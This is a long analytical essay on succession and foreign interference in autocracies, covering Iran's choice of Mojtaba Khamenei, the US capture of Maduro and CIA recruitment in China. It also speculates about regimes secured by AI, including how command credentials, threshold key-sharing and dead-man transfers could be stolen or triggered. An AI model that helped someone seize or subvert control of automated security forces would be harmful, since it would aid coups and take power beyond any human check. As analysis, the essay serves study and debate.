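While the clerics were still arguing, Trump told Axios that he had to be involved in choosing Iran's next leader, as he had been in Venezuela, and that he found Mojtaba unacceptable (*Trump says he must be involved in picking Iran's next leader*, 2026). The interview seems to have backfired, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested that his criticism may have helped Mojtaba's candidacy. Fassihi's sources said that rage at Trump and Israel's prime minister undermined the moderates, because the clerics became more interested in avenging their leader than in finding someone who could get the country out of the crisis.

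Later in March, Israel weakened the moderates further by killing Larijani, who had worked hardest to stop Mojtaba. *The Islamic Republic 3.0* describes him as a figure who brought competing factions together. Killing him made sense if Israel wanted to disrupt Iran's government, but it removed one of the few people who could have steered the succession towards a leader who would make peace.

Reuters reported in *White House eyes Iran’s parliament speaker Ghalibaf as potential US-backed leader* (2026) that the White House then considered Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, as a partner and even a future leader. Ghalibaf called reports of talks "fake news" (Vatanka, *Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf*, 2026). According to Fassihi, Ghalibaf had just helped install the man Trump had called unacceptable.

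The New York Times and Haaretz reported that Israel had explored making Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, the ultraconservative former president, a figurehead after the regime's fall, and that Israeli officials had met him secretly. His office called the reports "completely false", and nobody has independently confirmed them. DW's *Iran* (2026) quotes a former cleric once close to Ahmadinejad's government who thinks Ahmadinejad would have been useless because only people with ties to the Revolutionary Guards can now decide anything.

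In February the U.S. National Intelligence Council judged that killing Iran's leaders probably wouldn't bring in a new government, because the establishment would try to preserve continuity and no opposition coalition was in a position to take over. Price and Jalonick (2026) reported this in *U.S. intel assessment*, citing two anonymous people who knew of the council's report.

Foreign powers therefore had a lot of influence over when the succession happened and much less over who won it. They may well have changed the outcome, but in favour of Mojtaba, the candidate Washington had rejected. Fassihi concludes that he most likely wouldn't have risen if his father had died naturally.

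### Who rules Iran in late 2026

Mojtaba was injured in the strike that killed his father and has not appeared in public since. He avoids audio and video and communicates through written messages and deputies, according to *Tehran Games* (Azizi 2026). For months it was unclear whether he was in charge. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall 2026) reported that he missed the main ceremonies of his father's funeral in July without sending even a written message. That month *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (Asharq Al-Awsat 2026) described a group of soldiers, clerics and civilians making the decisions.

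The main split by then was over diplomacy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that 12 of the 13 members of the Supreme National Security Council had approved April's ceasefire deal with the United States, but that hardliners attacked it and both camps said Mojtaba was on their side. An outsider could easily overestimate this quarrel, because Al Majalla argues that most of the elite would welcome an agreement on the right terms and differ mainly over how much to concede and how fast. People who disagree about those terms don't necessarily want a foreign power's help against each other.

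In August Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards in the 1980s, became secretary of the council. He replaced Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr, another Guards veteran, who had voted for a memorandum of understanding with Washington that Rezaei had publicly questioned. Iran International (2026) interprets this as a change of networks more than of ideology, one that brought the council under Mojtaba's influence. On 29 November parliament voted 165 to 70 for the outline of a bill that would strengthen the leader's oversight of the Intelligence Ministry and let a non-cleric run it, according to The Levant Files' *Iran's Wartime Power Shift* (2026). Three days later an association of clerics in Qom declared Mojtaba a *marja*, a religious authority whose rulings Shiites may choose to follow. Stephen N R's *Unseen for nine months* (2026) notes that his father had waited five years for the same recognition.

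Azizi concludes that Mojtaba is consolidating power. That may be right, but the Guards could instead be consolidating it in his name, and the two would be hard to tell apart from outside. Mojtaba owed his position to the Guards, his new security chief comes from their ranks, and nobody outside a small circle can check where his written orders come from. Either way, the regime has survived nine months of war and an American naval blockade. At the end of November, the security chief told American television that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington accepted Iran's terms.

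### What usually follows a dictator's death

The Iranian regime's survival fits the historical record. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that the regime outlasted the ruler in 92% of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. Geddes and colleagues found that regimes survived about 55% of leadership changes of all kinds. A dictator who dies in office has usually dealt with his strongest rivals, and the people around him have a lot to lose if the system collapses, so they may agree on a successor even if they hate each other.

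Assassination could be different, because it gives the elite no time to prepare. Its effects are hard to measure because would-be killers may choose moments when a regime is already in trouble. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, addresses this problem by comparing attempts that killed the leader with attempts that didn't. Once somebody has fired a shot or set off a bomb, luck largely determines whether the leader dies, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar. The paper covers 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after a successful attempt on an autocrat than after a failed one.

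That effect is real, but much smaller than a foreign government would want before starting a war. It is the difference in outcomes between successful and failed assassination attempts, so some of it could come from rulers who survive and then crack down. In Iran the attackers also went on to bomb the body that chooses the next leader, which a lone gunman doesn't do. And they were the national enemy, which gave hardliners an argument they wouldn't have had if a dissident had killed Khamenei.

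The two findings are compatible. Most regimes survive the loss of a ruler, but his death still makes larger changes somewhat more likely. A rival state could reasonably see a succession as an opportunity without expecting it to end the regime.

### The trouble with naming an heir

A ruler who wants his regime to survive him has reason to name an heir. His supporters want to know that somebody will protect their jobs, money and lives after he dies. Without an heir, each of them has to guess who will win, and an ambitious general may try to seize power while the ruler is still alive. But a named heir is also dangerous, because he gains from the ruler's early death and people thinking of their own futures start to court him. The economist Gordon Tullock wrote about this problem in the 1980s.

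Hereditary monarchies found a partial solution. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and found that they were less likely to be overthrown where the eldest son inherited than where nobles elected the king or the crown passed to a brother. An eldest son is usually a generation younger than his father, so he can wait to inherit. A brother of about the same age as the king may never rule unless he seizes the throne. Everyone also knows who the heir is, so backing somebody else is less attractive.

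Modern dictators can get some of this benefit without a dynasty. Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found in *Countering Coups* (2017) that dictatorships with institutionalised succession rules faced a lower risk of coups. They argue that such rules give some members of the elite more to gain by waiting than by plotting, so a plotter has fewer people to recruit. Governments that feel secure may be more willing to adopt such rules, so Frantz and Stein also used statistical methods meant to separate this effect from that of the rules themselves, and still found the lower risk.

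There was a rule about who would choose Khamenei's successor, but he had no public heir. He kept the names of his three preferred successors within a small circle, which avoided creating a rival but left his wishes with little force once he was dead. His aides had to persuade 88 clerics that a will was genuine and that it mattered, and some of the clerics replied that the constitution didn't oblige them to follow it.

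Foreign powers can exploit a succession whether or not the ruler has named an heir. If he has, they know whom to cultivate, blackmail or kill. If he hasn't, several contenders might want money, intelligence or a promise of recognition. Iran's experience suggests that making such offers openly can ruin the person they are meant to help, so a competent intelligence service would presumably make them in secret.

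### Would longer lives make dictatorships last?

Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that succession did more than anything else to soften Soviet and Chinese rule. Stalin and Mao kept their systems brutal until they died, and their successors then dismantled much of the terror. On this view, medicine that let such rulers live indefinitely would be very dangerous. Caplan's claim is consistent with Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's 92% figure, because the Communist parties stayed in power in both countries while their rule became less cruel.

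But these are only two countries, and succession doesn't reliably soften a regime. North Korea has handed power from father to son twice without softening much, and Mojtaba's backers chose him partly because they expected him to take a hard line.

The futures researcher Anders Sandberg reached a more reassuring conclusion about ageing. He fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to data on political leaders to estimate how factors such as age change the risk of losing power at each point in time. When he used the model to simulate dictators who don't age, they stayed in power only about four years longer on average, compared with a typical tenure of around 12 years. Relatively few dictators grow too old to rule, because the people around them usually remove them first.

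This is hard to apply to an AI-secured regime, because automation is supposed to protect the ruler from those same people. Sandberg's numbers can show roughly how much this matters. If a dictator who never aged would last 16 years on average, and his risk were constant, he would have a 1 in 16 chance of losing power each year. If automated security removed nine-tenths of that risk, he would last 160 years on average. Abolishing ageing would then add well over a century, since a ruler who aged would die long before that. The real risk isn't constant (Sandberg finds that it is high for new dictators, falls as they get rid of competitors, and slowly rises again), so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that Sandberg's figure of four years depends on coups remaining common.

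An average is also a poor guide to extreme cases. If one dictator in fifty could stay in power for a thousand years, the historical data would hardly show it, and he would matter more than the other 49.

The political scientist Jacob Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Possible reasons include better medicine and better methods of staying in power. For now, this probably makes succession a more pressing problem for autocracies, because an older ruler is closer to death, and his rivals and foreign intelligence services can plan for his death.

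AI could also let a ruler enforce his choice of successor after he dies. Khamenei's will failed because living people had to carry it out and enough of them didn't want to. A ruler could instruct an AI system that controlled the security forces to obey only his chosen successor. The system could also keep the name secret until his death, so that nobody would know which heir to court or kill. This wouldn't fully reassure the elite, because each commander might suspect that the heir was an enemy. A foreign intelligence service would also try hard to read the instructions or secretly change them. After the ruler's death, nobody would have the authority to say that the altered version was wrong.

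### Command credentials as the prize

The Guards had to persuade many people in March because power in Iran was widely spread. They needed clerics to vote, officials to accept the result and soldiers to keep obeying. In an AI-secured regime, much of that power would come with the command credentials, meaning the passwords, cryptographic keys and identity checks by which automated forces recognise a legitimate order. Someone who obtained these credentials might not need to lobby 88 clerics for their votes.

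Planning a succession would then mean deciding who holds the keys to the AI system. If only the ruler has them, they may be lost when he dies, leaving the machines following their last orders or doing nothing. If the heir has a copy, he could take power while the ruler is still alive. The ruler could have the system transfer control automatically when he stops checking in, but then an enemy could trigger the transfer by cutting off his communications. In early March nobody could contact Mojtaba directly, for security reasons, so a system of this kind might have treated him as dead.

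Another option is to split the credentials among several people using threshold secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method. With *n* holders, any *k* of them can act together, and a smaller group can do nothing. A foreign power would have to win over *k* holders to take control, or kill or isolate *n* − *k* + 1 to freeze the forces. With five holders and a threshold of three, both numbers are three. Raising the threshold to five would force an attacker to recruit all five holders to take control, but would let it freeze the system by removing one. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so unless the ruler adds holders, he can make one attack harder only by making the other easier. Adding holders would give foreigners more people to approach and rebuild the elite that automation was meant to replace.

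Splitting the keys would also create a new target, because a meeting like the one Israel struck on 28 February could put most of the key holders in one building.

A succession fought over credentials would probably be faster than Iran's, and harder for the losers to accept. Larijani could halt an announcement and the moderates could reopen a vote because the Guards still needed other people's consent. If one faction had taken control of the machines on the first night, its opponents would have had little to bargain with. Each faction would therefore have a strong reason to get the credentials before the ruler died. A foreign state that could offer a stolen copy would be a much more useful ally than one offering diplomatic recognition.

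A succession could also be hard to detect. Iranians already receive written orders from a leader they have neither seen nor heard since the war began. If machines accept any order with the right key, whoever holds the key could rule in the name of a man who is incapacitated or dead, and a foreign power that stole it could issue a few orders of its own.

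## The capture of Nicolás Maduro and secret contacts with his government

Eight weeks before the strike on Khamenei, the United States removed another ruler and left his regime in place. On 3 January 2026, American special forces seized Nicolás Maduro, president of Venezuela since 2013, at his compound in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Two days later his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. She and her brother Jorge, the head of the National Assembly, had reportedly been in secret contact with Washington for months. It seems that an insider told the CIA where Maduro was, and that some of his closest colleagues indicated they would cooperate with the United States once he was gone.

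### The informant and the raid

The CIA put a small team into Venezuela in August 2025 to learn Maduro's habits. General Caine said afterwards that the team had found out where he lived and travelled, what he ate and wore, and what pets he had. *Inside the operation*, by Liptak, Khurshudyan and colleagues, reports that the agency also had a source inside the Venezuelan government. *How the US captured Venezuelan President Maduro* (Fiji Times, 2026), a Reuters reconstruction, cites two people who described this source as close to Maduro and ready to pinpoint his location during the raid. Stealth drones watched him almost constantly, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, helped with geolocation.

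Drones can watch a house for months, but the soldiers had to know that Maduro would be there on the night of the raid. They had practised on an exact replica of the building. Defense One's *US spy agencies contributed to operation that captured Maduro* (2026) reports that more than 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases, some to bomb air defences, and that Donald Trump said American "expertise" had turned off most of the lights in Caracas. The helicopters reached the compound at about 2 a.m. local time. Maduro ran for a steel safe room but didn't reach it in time, and within two and a half hours he was over the sea.

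Everything known about the informant comes from anonymous officials. L'Orient Today's *CIA source within the Venezuelan government helped locate Maduro* (2026), which summarises the New York Times, notes that the circumstances of the recruitment are unclear. Washington had offered $50 million for information leading to Maduro's capture, but the informant may have had other motives. The officials would have had reason to spread the story even if it were false, because it would set Maduro's former colleagues looking for a traitor. Still, several news organisations heard it from their own sources, and an informant would explain why the soldiers were so confident of finding him at home.

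The White House had hoped to avoid a raid. One official told Liptak and colleagues that in early December the administration thought Maduro's support was weakening, and that it began planning the operation when this belief faded. The New York Times reports that Trump approved planning in November, so the administration may have been planning the raid while it still hoped to avoid one. More than 15,000 troops in the region and a phone call in which Trump pressed Maduro to leave had not caused an open split among the Venezuelan elite.

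### What the Rodríguez siblings offered

The most detailed account of the contacts comes from The Guardian, as reported in Firstpost's *Did Venezuela's Delcy Rodríguez cut a deal with Trump before Maduro’s capture?* (2026). The Guardian's anonymous sources said that Delcy Rodríguez and her brother Jorge began signalling their willingness to cooperate months before the raid, through intermediaries, to American and Qatari officials. The messages became more frequent in the autumn and continued after Maduro refused Trump's demand in late November. One American involved said that by December she was communicating that "Maduro needs to go". Another person said she had promised to work with whatever came afterwards. But the sources said that neither sibling had agreed to help remove Maduro, and one official explained that she was afraid of him.

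Rodríguez denied at least part of this. In October 2025 the Miami Herald reported that she had proposed leading an interim government if Maduro retired to a safe haven. She publicly denounced the report. On the day of the raid she appeared on television with ministers and commanders, demanded Maduro's release and said he was the country's only president. Debre and Goodman (2026), in *Maduro’s deputy demands his release after U.S. arrest*, report that Trump told journalists the same day that she had promised Secretary of State Marco Rubio, "We'll do whatever you need". Her defiance isn't strong evidence against a deal, because a disloyal deputy surrounded by armed men would have said the same things as a loyal one.

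It is also hard to tell which contacts were secret from Maduro. Velez's *In Qatar-mediated talks, Machado was not part of US plan* quotes a Qatari source who said that Qatar mediated at both governments' request, and that their talks covered what Venezuela might look like if Maduro stepped down. American officials also dealt openly with the siblings on deportation flights and prisoners. Maduro may have authorised many of these conversations. Before the raid, American officials had also talked to Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, who oversees the police.

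Two sources placed Delcy Rodríguez on Margarita Island, a holiday resort, on the night of the raid. That looks suspicious, but none of these accounts shows that she or her brother knew the date in advance, told the Americans where Maduro was sleeping, or had any connection with the CIA's informant.

### Why Washington kept Maduro's government

María Corina Machado, the opposition leader and Nobel Peace Prize winner, expected to take power with her ally Edmundo González, whom many regard as the real winner of the 2024 presidential election. A classified CIA assessment helped persuade Trump against this. Two people told Reuters for *CIA brief warns Maduro allies likely to hold stability after power shift* (2026) that the assessment found senior Maduro loyalists, including Rodríguez, best placed to maintain stability if he lost power. According to The Nightly's *Venezuela takeover*, the reasoning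 was that Machado and González would struggle to govern against resistance from the security services, drug cartels and politicians in Maduro's party.

The assessment was narrow. Okaz, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that it neither called for Maduro's removal nor considered how he might lose power. It judged who could keep order in the short term, and people who already command the police will nearly always do well by that standard. A regime that has locked up or exiled its opponents can therefore make itself the only partner a cautious foreign power will consider. Velez's Qatari source said that neither side had even discussed Machado in the transition talks.

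A foreign power also needs fewer resources to work with insiders than to replace them. The US had assembled enough force to seize Maduro, but *Making sense of the US military operation in Venezuela*, from the MIT Security Studies Program, points out that the US had not assembled a ground army that could run the country.

### What changed under Delcy Rodríguez

Rodríguez's public defiance lasted about a day. After Trump threatened that she would "pay a very big price", she invited Washington to cooperate with her, according to bne IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Delcy Rodriguez extends olive branch to Trump in shift from defiance* (2026). The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, flew to Caracas in mid-January and told her that Venezuela could no longer shelter America's adversaries. The government had relied on Russian, Chinese and Cuban support. She proposed letting foreign companies invest in new oil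 fields without giving the state oil company a majority share. She also released some political prisoners and approved the sale of 30 to 50 million barrels of oil to the United States.

*Venezuela's Best Chance for Democracy* (Tarre, 2026) attributes this cooperation to Washington's credible threat of force and its control over Venezuela's oil income. The cooperation was grudging. The Algemeiner's *US Intelligence Raises Doubts About Venezuela Leader's Cooperation* (2026) reports that by the end of January she had said in a speech that she was tired of American interference, and that American intelligence officials doubted she would fully cooperate.

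Rodríguez was still acting president in the autumn. *Trump's Strategy for Venezuela's Political Transition* (Colon, 2026) sets out a plan for ending her rule that a senior State Department official described on 26 October. Venezuela would renew its supreme court by mid-December and then its electoral council. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency permanently vacant, allowing elections in 2027. The constitution requires the government to call an election within 30 days of such a declaration. RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026) reports that Machado has returned to Venezuela and offered to negotiate, and that Rodríguez has called her return a "show".

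Three days after the State Department's briefing, Rodríguez promised elections but set no date. She said that only someone who knew the Venezuelan state from the inside could lead the transition. "I am the right person," she added, according to MercoPress. In November, Pimentel described Rubio's route to elections as trapped in political uncertainty in *Transición política en Venezuela es parte de un acuerdo bipartidista en EEUU*.

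The United States removed a ruler and changed some of his government's policies, but it hasn't ended the regime in Geddes and colleagues' sense, because Rodríguez comes from Maduro's own circle. Within days of the raid, the political scientist Alexander Downes suggested in Defense Priorities' *Trump’s new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026) that it might turn out to be more a decapitation than a full regime change. If there is a competitive election in 2027, the raid could still turn out to have begun the regime's end.

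The distinction wouldn't comfort a ruler. If a foreign power threatens the whole regime, commanders and ministers have a strong reason to defend him, because they would lose power too. If it wants only to remove him, and perhaps to gain access to oil, they can keep their jobs by doing nothing. Maduro might have been safer if the United States had insisted on installing Machado.

### How often covert regime change succeeds

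In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke used declassified documents to identify 64 covert American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. She defines a covert attempt as an operation that the intervening state doesn't publicly acknowledge and that aims to replace another state's political leadership by significantly altering its ruling elite, administration or institutions. She counts an attempt as a success if the forces the United States backed came to power during the mission. By that standard, 25 of the 64 covert attempts succeeded (39%), compared with about two-thirds of the six overt attempts.

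The rate varied greatly with the method and the target:

| Covert method or target | Success |
|---|---|
| Assassination | 0 of 3 |
| Support for armed dissidents | 4 of 35 |
| Military coups, all targets | 9 of 13 |
| Military coups against authoritarian regimes | 3 of 6 |
| Interference in elections | 12 of 16 |
| All methods, against Soviet allies | 10.3% |
| All methods, against American allies | 69.6% |

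These figures don't measure how much difference the United States made. Many of the parties it funded were already ahead in the polls, and some of the coups might have happened anyway. O'Rourke found that covert action worked best where the opposition was already strong and needed only a little help. Large operations are hard to hide, so the United States could seldom give a weak opposition enough help to win without revealing its own role.

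An AI-secured regime would probably resemble the Soviet allies more than the average target, since it would have a strong security apparatus and a weak opposition. That makes 10% a better starting point than 39%, though Soviet forces also protected those governments, and an AI-secured regime might not have such a patron. The coup figures are even less useful, because all six authoritarian governments in that group were personalist or military regimes, and the plotters could recruit human soldiers.

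Venezuela is hard to classify in the data. The United States used covert agents, but it announced the raid within hours, and the person who came to power was the ruler's deputy. The US aim was also hardly a secret by October 2025, when *The regime change temptation in Venezuela* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2025) said that a series of strikes on alleged drug boats seemed to have become a campaign to overthrow Maduro.

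O'Rourke's findings on what happens after a covert operation succeeds may be more relevant. A new leader faces many of the same domestic pressures that made the last one resist American demands, so the only leaders who served Washington's interests for long were those who depended heavily on its aid. That dependence made them unpopular, and assassins, rebels, coup plotters or foreign armies later removed about half of the governments that covert operations had brought to power. Rodríguez has the same problem. According to CSIS's *From Regime Change to Regime Management*, in January she still relied on Cabello and the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino, who commanded the armed men and might have turned on her if she had seemed too obedient to Washington.

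### The insider's choice

An insider who considers joining a plot has to weigh its chance of success, his reward, his punishment if it fails, and what he thinks other insiders will do. A simple model shows how these fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the plot succeeds, *R* the reward for having joined it, *C* the cost of punishment if it fails, and *L* what he loses if he stays loyal and the ruler falls anyway. Joining is worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and staying loyal is worth −*pL*. If his own decision doesn't affect *p*, he gains by joining only when

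*p* > *C* / (*R* + *L* + *C*).

Suppose the punishment is nine times as bad as the reward is good, and loyal officials would keep their jobs under a new ruler. The insider should join only if the plot has more than a 90% chance of success. If loyal officials would instead suffer a loss eight times the size of the reward, such as a long prison sentence, the required chance of success falls to 50%.

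His beliefs about other people matter because *p* depends on how many of them join. Every member of an elite may want the ruler gone and still do nothing because each expects the others to stay loyal. The sociologist David Smilde described a similar situation in Venezuela, telling Debre and Goodman that the country's leaders had all seen the value of staying united and that Cabello knew his fate was tied to Maduro's.

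A foreign power can change every term. The $50 million bounty raised *R*, as would an offer of office or diplomatic recognition. Promising to get an informant and his family out of the country lowers *C*. Sanctions and indictments can raise *L* if the foreign power will drop them for people who defect. Rodríguez had avoided indictment, but American drug investigators had listed her as a priority target, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Washington could therefore threaten to act on the listing or offer to ignore it. Cabello already faced drug charges, so he would have needed a much better offer. An intelligence service can change beliefs by telling one minister that another is already talking, although none of the accounts describes the Americans doing this.

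The United States made the largest difference to *p*, by carrying out the violent part of the operation itself. Rodríguez only had to say that she would cooperate if Maduro lost power, rather than choose between joining a coup and defending him. Saying so required no troops or accomplices, and her official dealings with American diplomats gave her an excuse for being in touch. Such a promise is worth making even if the ruler will probably stay in power, so many officials who would never join a plot might make one.

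The ruler's surveillance of his elite makes plotting against him less attractive by raising the chance of punishment and lowering the chance of success. People who think they are being monitored through their phones and cars stop sounding out their colleagues, so they learn less about who else is unhappy. The ruler, meanwhile, can find out who is wavering and buy them off or arrest them. But surveillance can backfire if an insider thinks the software has already marked him as disloyal, because he then expects punishment whether or not he acts and has less to lose by joining a plot.

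Surveillance is most effective against plots that need many people. O'Rourke cites an estimate by Herbert Weisshart, a former CIA officer, that a ten-person anti-Soviet resistance cell had a 50% chance of already being penetrated by the security forces. If each member carried the same independent risk, that risk would be about 7%. Surveillance that raised it to 20% would bring the cell's risk to 89%, while a lone informant would still have an 80% chance of escaping notice. The real risks aren't independent, but it still seems right that better surveillance would expose groups more than lone informants. AI surveillance would probably stop most coups well before it stopped every official willing to tell a foreign power where the ruler slept.

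Surveillance also requires someone to read the results. As vice-president, Rodríguez oversaw the intelligence service, so one of the officials best placed to discover secret contacts with Washington was among those having them. An AI system that reported directly to Maduro might have solved this problem, but it would still have had to distinguish an authorised conversation about deportation flights from an unauthorised one about his removal, and it would have picked up little of what intermediaries said in Doha.

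Automated security forces would have changed the aftermath more. Washington wanted Rodríguez and her colleagues because police and soldiers would obey them. If Venezuela's security forces had been machines that took orders only from Maduro, she could have promised much less, and the Americans would have needed either his command credentials or an occupying army. That prospect might have deterred the raid. But the Americans captured Maduro alive, so they could have tried to make him hand over the credentials.

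## CIA recruitment in China under mass surveillance

Maduro's government was badly placed to catch the CIA's informant, because the vice-president who oversaw its intelligence service was reportedly in touch with Washington herself. China watches its officials much more closely than Venezuela did and has destroyed one American network of informants, but the CIA says it is recruiting there again. If secret contact with insiders can survive in China, it can probably survive for some time in an AI-secured regime too.

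### How China broke the CIA's network

The CIA's informants in China began to disappear in 2010. Over the next two years China killed or imprisoned as many as 20 of them, according to DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017), which summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with ten current and former American officials. The Chinese reportedly shot one informant in front of colleagues in the courtyard of a government building. Newstalk compares the losses to those caused by the CIA officer Aldrich Ames and the FBI agent Robert Hanssen, who betrayed American informants in the Soviet Union and Russia.

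The CIA and the FBI started a joint investigation, code-named Honey Badger, but the investigators couldn't agree on the cause of the losses. Some thought China had cracked the encrypted system that the CIA used to communicate with its informants, while others suspected a traitor. Axios' *China killed or imprisoned CIA sources to stop US spying* (2017) reports that suspicion fell on a former officer who had access to informants' identities and left the CIA shortly before the losses began. The FBI arrested this man, Jerry Chun Shing Lee, in 2018, and he later pleaded guilty to conspiring to give China defence secrets. Goldman's *Ex-CIA Officer Suspected of Compromising Chinese Informants is Arrested* cites former officials who blamed a combination of treachery, hacked communications and sloppy work by CIA officers in China.

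Time's *CIA Videos Seek to Recruit CCP Spies* attributes the exposure of informants mostly to the CIA's botched communication system, which the agency had reportedly secured by 2013. It remains unclear how many informants each failure exposed.

Neither explanation has much to do with mass surveillance. China broke the network before its police had most of the facial recognition they use now, and it seems to have found the informants through weaknesses on the CIA's side, without needing to notice officials behaving oddly. The episode is therefore weak evidence that watching officials closely catches spies, and better evidence that a single weakness can expose informants who have never met.

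Suppose the CIA has 20 informants and China has a 20% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The CIA should expect to lose four and has practically no chance of losing them all. Now suppose instead that the informants all use one communication system, which China has a 20% chance of breaking, and that China catches all of them if it breaks the system and none if it doesn't. The expected loss is still four, but the CIA now has a 20% chance of losing all 20. A lone informant is safer than a group of plotters, as Weisshart's estimate suggested, but only if nothing connects him to the CIA's other informants.

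### Ubiquitous technical surveillance

An informant can avoid a shared communication system by meeting a CIA officer in person, but what American agencies call ubiquitous technical surveillance has made this much riskier. The FBI defines it as the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people to things, events or locations. The data comes from cameras and physical surveillance, phones and other devices, financial transactions, travel records such as hotel stays and border crossings, and online activity.

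Most of these records reveal little on their own. Suppose an American diplomat who secretly works for the CIA meets a Chinese official in a park. A camera records the diplomat going in, and phone data places the official nearby, along with hundreds of other people. But if the two also stayed at the same hotel in another city, the official may be the only person recorded near the diplomat both times. Leaving the phone at home might not help the official, because investigators could notice that it stops moving whenever the diplomat goes out.

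Investigators who identify a CIA officer can also search stored data for everyone the officer met over the years, so the officer's mistake can expose even informants who made no mistakes. Biometrics, such as fingerprints and facial measurements, make it harder for the officer to adopt a new identity, because someone who has crossed a border under one name can't safely cross it again under another.

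An attacker doesn't need a state's resources to identify an official's contacts through surveillance. The US Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes a 2018 case in which a person connected to Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán's drug cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched the American embassy in Mexico City, picked out an FBI attaché, and used the attaché's phone number to get call records and locations. The hacker then used the city's cameras to follow the attaché and identify the people the attaché met. According to the agent, the cartel used this information to intimidate potential informants and witnesses, and killed some of them. China's security services could track an official's contacts in Beijing without hacking, because they can use the state's own cameras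 and demand records from phone companies and hotels.

Some officials at the FBI and the CIA called the threat "existential", but the inspector general found the FBI's response inadequate. In 2023 the bureau assembled a team of senior executives to identify its weaknesses. The team's written analysis was a single page of generalities that omitted most of the specific weaknesses the FBI's counterintelligence division had already found. Nobody had clear authority to lead the response to a breach, and the advanced training was optional and had few places. The audit is about the FBI, and its public version blacks out the part on the CIA, so it doesn't show how well the CIA protects informants in China.

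Surveillance can also help spies. If the CIA hacked Beijing's cameras as Israel hacked Tehran's, it could check whether anyone was following its officers, or whether the police had started watching an informant's home.

### The CIA's appeals in Mandarin

Online contact avoids some of the risks of meeting in person, at least at first, and the CIA now advertises it publicly. According to Daily Sabah's *CIA releases Mandarin videos to lure Chinese officials into spying*, in October 2024 the agency began publishing instructions for contacting it securely from China, Iran and North Korea, citing earlier success with Russians.

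Two videos followed in May 2025. ABC News' *CIA makes recruiting push for spies in China* (2025) describes their fictional main characters, a senior official and a junior staffer who have both seen colleagues "disappear". One says he needs a backup plan, and both contact the CIA over the dark web, a part of the internet that helps users hide their identity and location. A CIA official quoted in *CIA Boosts Social Media Campaign to Recruit Chinese Officials* said the agency wanted to learn about China's intelligence services, technology and military, among other things.

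In February 2026, just weeks after the purge of China's top general, the CIA released a video aimed at military officers (Business Recorder, *CIA makes new push to recruit Chinese military officers as informants*, 2026). Its hero is a mid-level officer who watches political loyalists replace qualified commanders and worries about his daughter's future. These videos appeal mainly to fear and disillusionment. In terms of the insider's choice described for Venezuela, they try to persuade an official that he could lose a great deal by staying loyal, a claim that each new purge makes more believable.

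A CIA official told CBS News that the agency's earlier videos had "inspired new sources" and that "if the videos didn't work, we wouldn't be releasing more videos". The agency declined to give specific figures, *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers* reports. *CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video* reports that American officials have also indicated that the CIA has made progress in rebuilding its network in China.

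The CIA's continued release of recruitment videos is weak evidence that they work, because an agency that had recruited nobody might keep releasing them to make Beijing think it had spies. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the first two videos got more than 5 million views in a day, but China blocks YouTube and X, so many of the viewers were presumably outside the country. Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025) found that many Chinese people considered the videos unappealing, but the CIA needs only a handful of people with the right access. A bigger problem is that some of the volunteers may be working for Chinese counterintelligence.

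Online recruitment also has the weakness that seems to have destroyed the first network. If many volunteers use the same system and China breaks it, China could find them all. The CIA has presumably learned from that failure, but Chinese investigators can also read its published instructions.

After the February video, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian promised "all necessary measures" against infiltration and sabotage. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that information held by Chinese companies in fields such as AI and semiconductors could count as intelligence for the agency. China responded by calling the CIA a "bandit", according to CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026). A Global Times commentary on the Chinese military's website, *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), described the agency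 as trying to prove that it wasn't obsolete.

### The case against Zhang Youxia

Xi Jinping has purged military leaders throughout his rule, as part of an anti-corruption drive that Cohen says has punished more than 200,000 officials. More than 20 senior officers have lost their posts or come under investigation since 2023. The most surprising case began in January 2026, when Beijing announced that it was investigating General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Only Xi outranked him in the military, and The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) describes him as Xi's close ally. General Liu Zhenli, the chief of staff of the joint staff department, was also put under investigation. Both men lost their seats on the commission in August, according to AFP's *China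 removes high-ranking officers Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli from key military body* (2026).

The party leadership decided to expel Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in September. The official charges in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) are forming "self-serving cliques", being disloyal and dishonest to the party, and taking huge bribes for helping others get promoted. Associated Press' *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026) reports that they also failed to supervise their relatives and close staff. Military prosecutors now have both cases.

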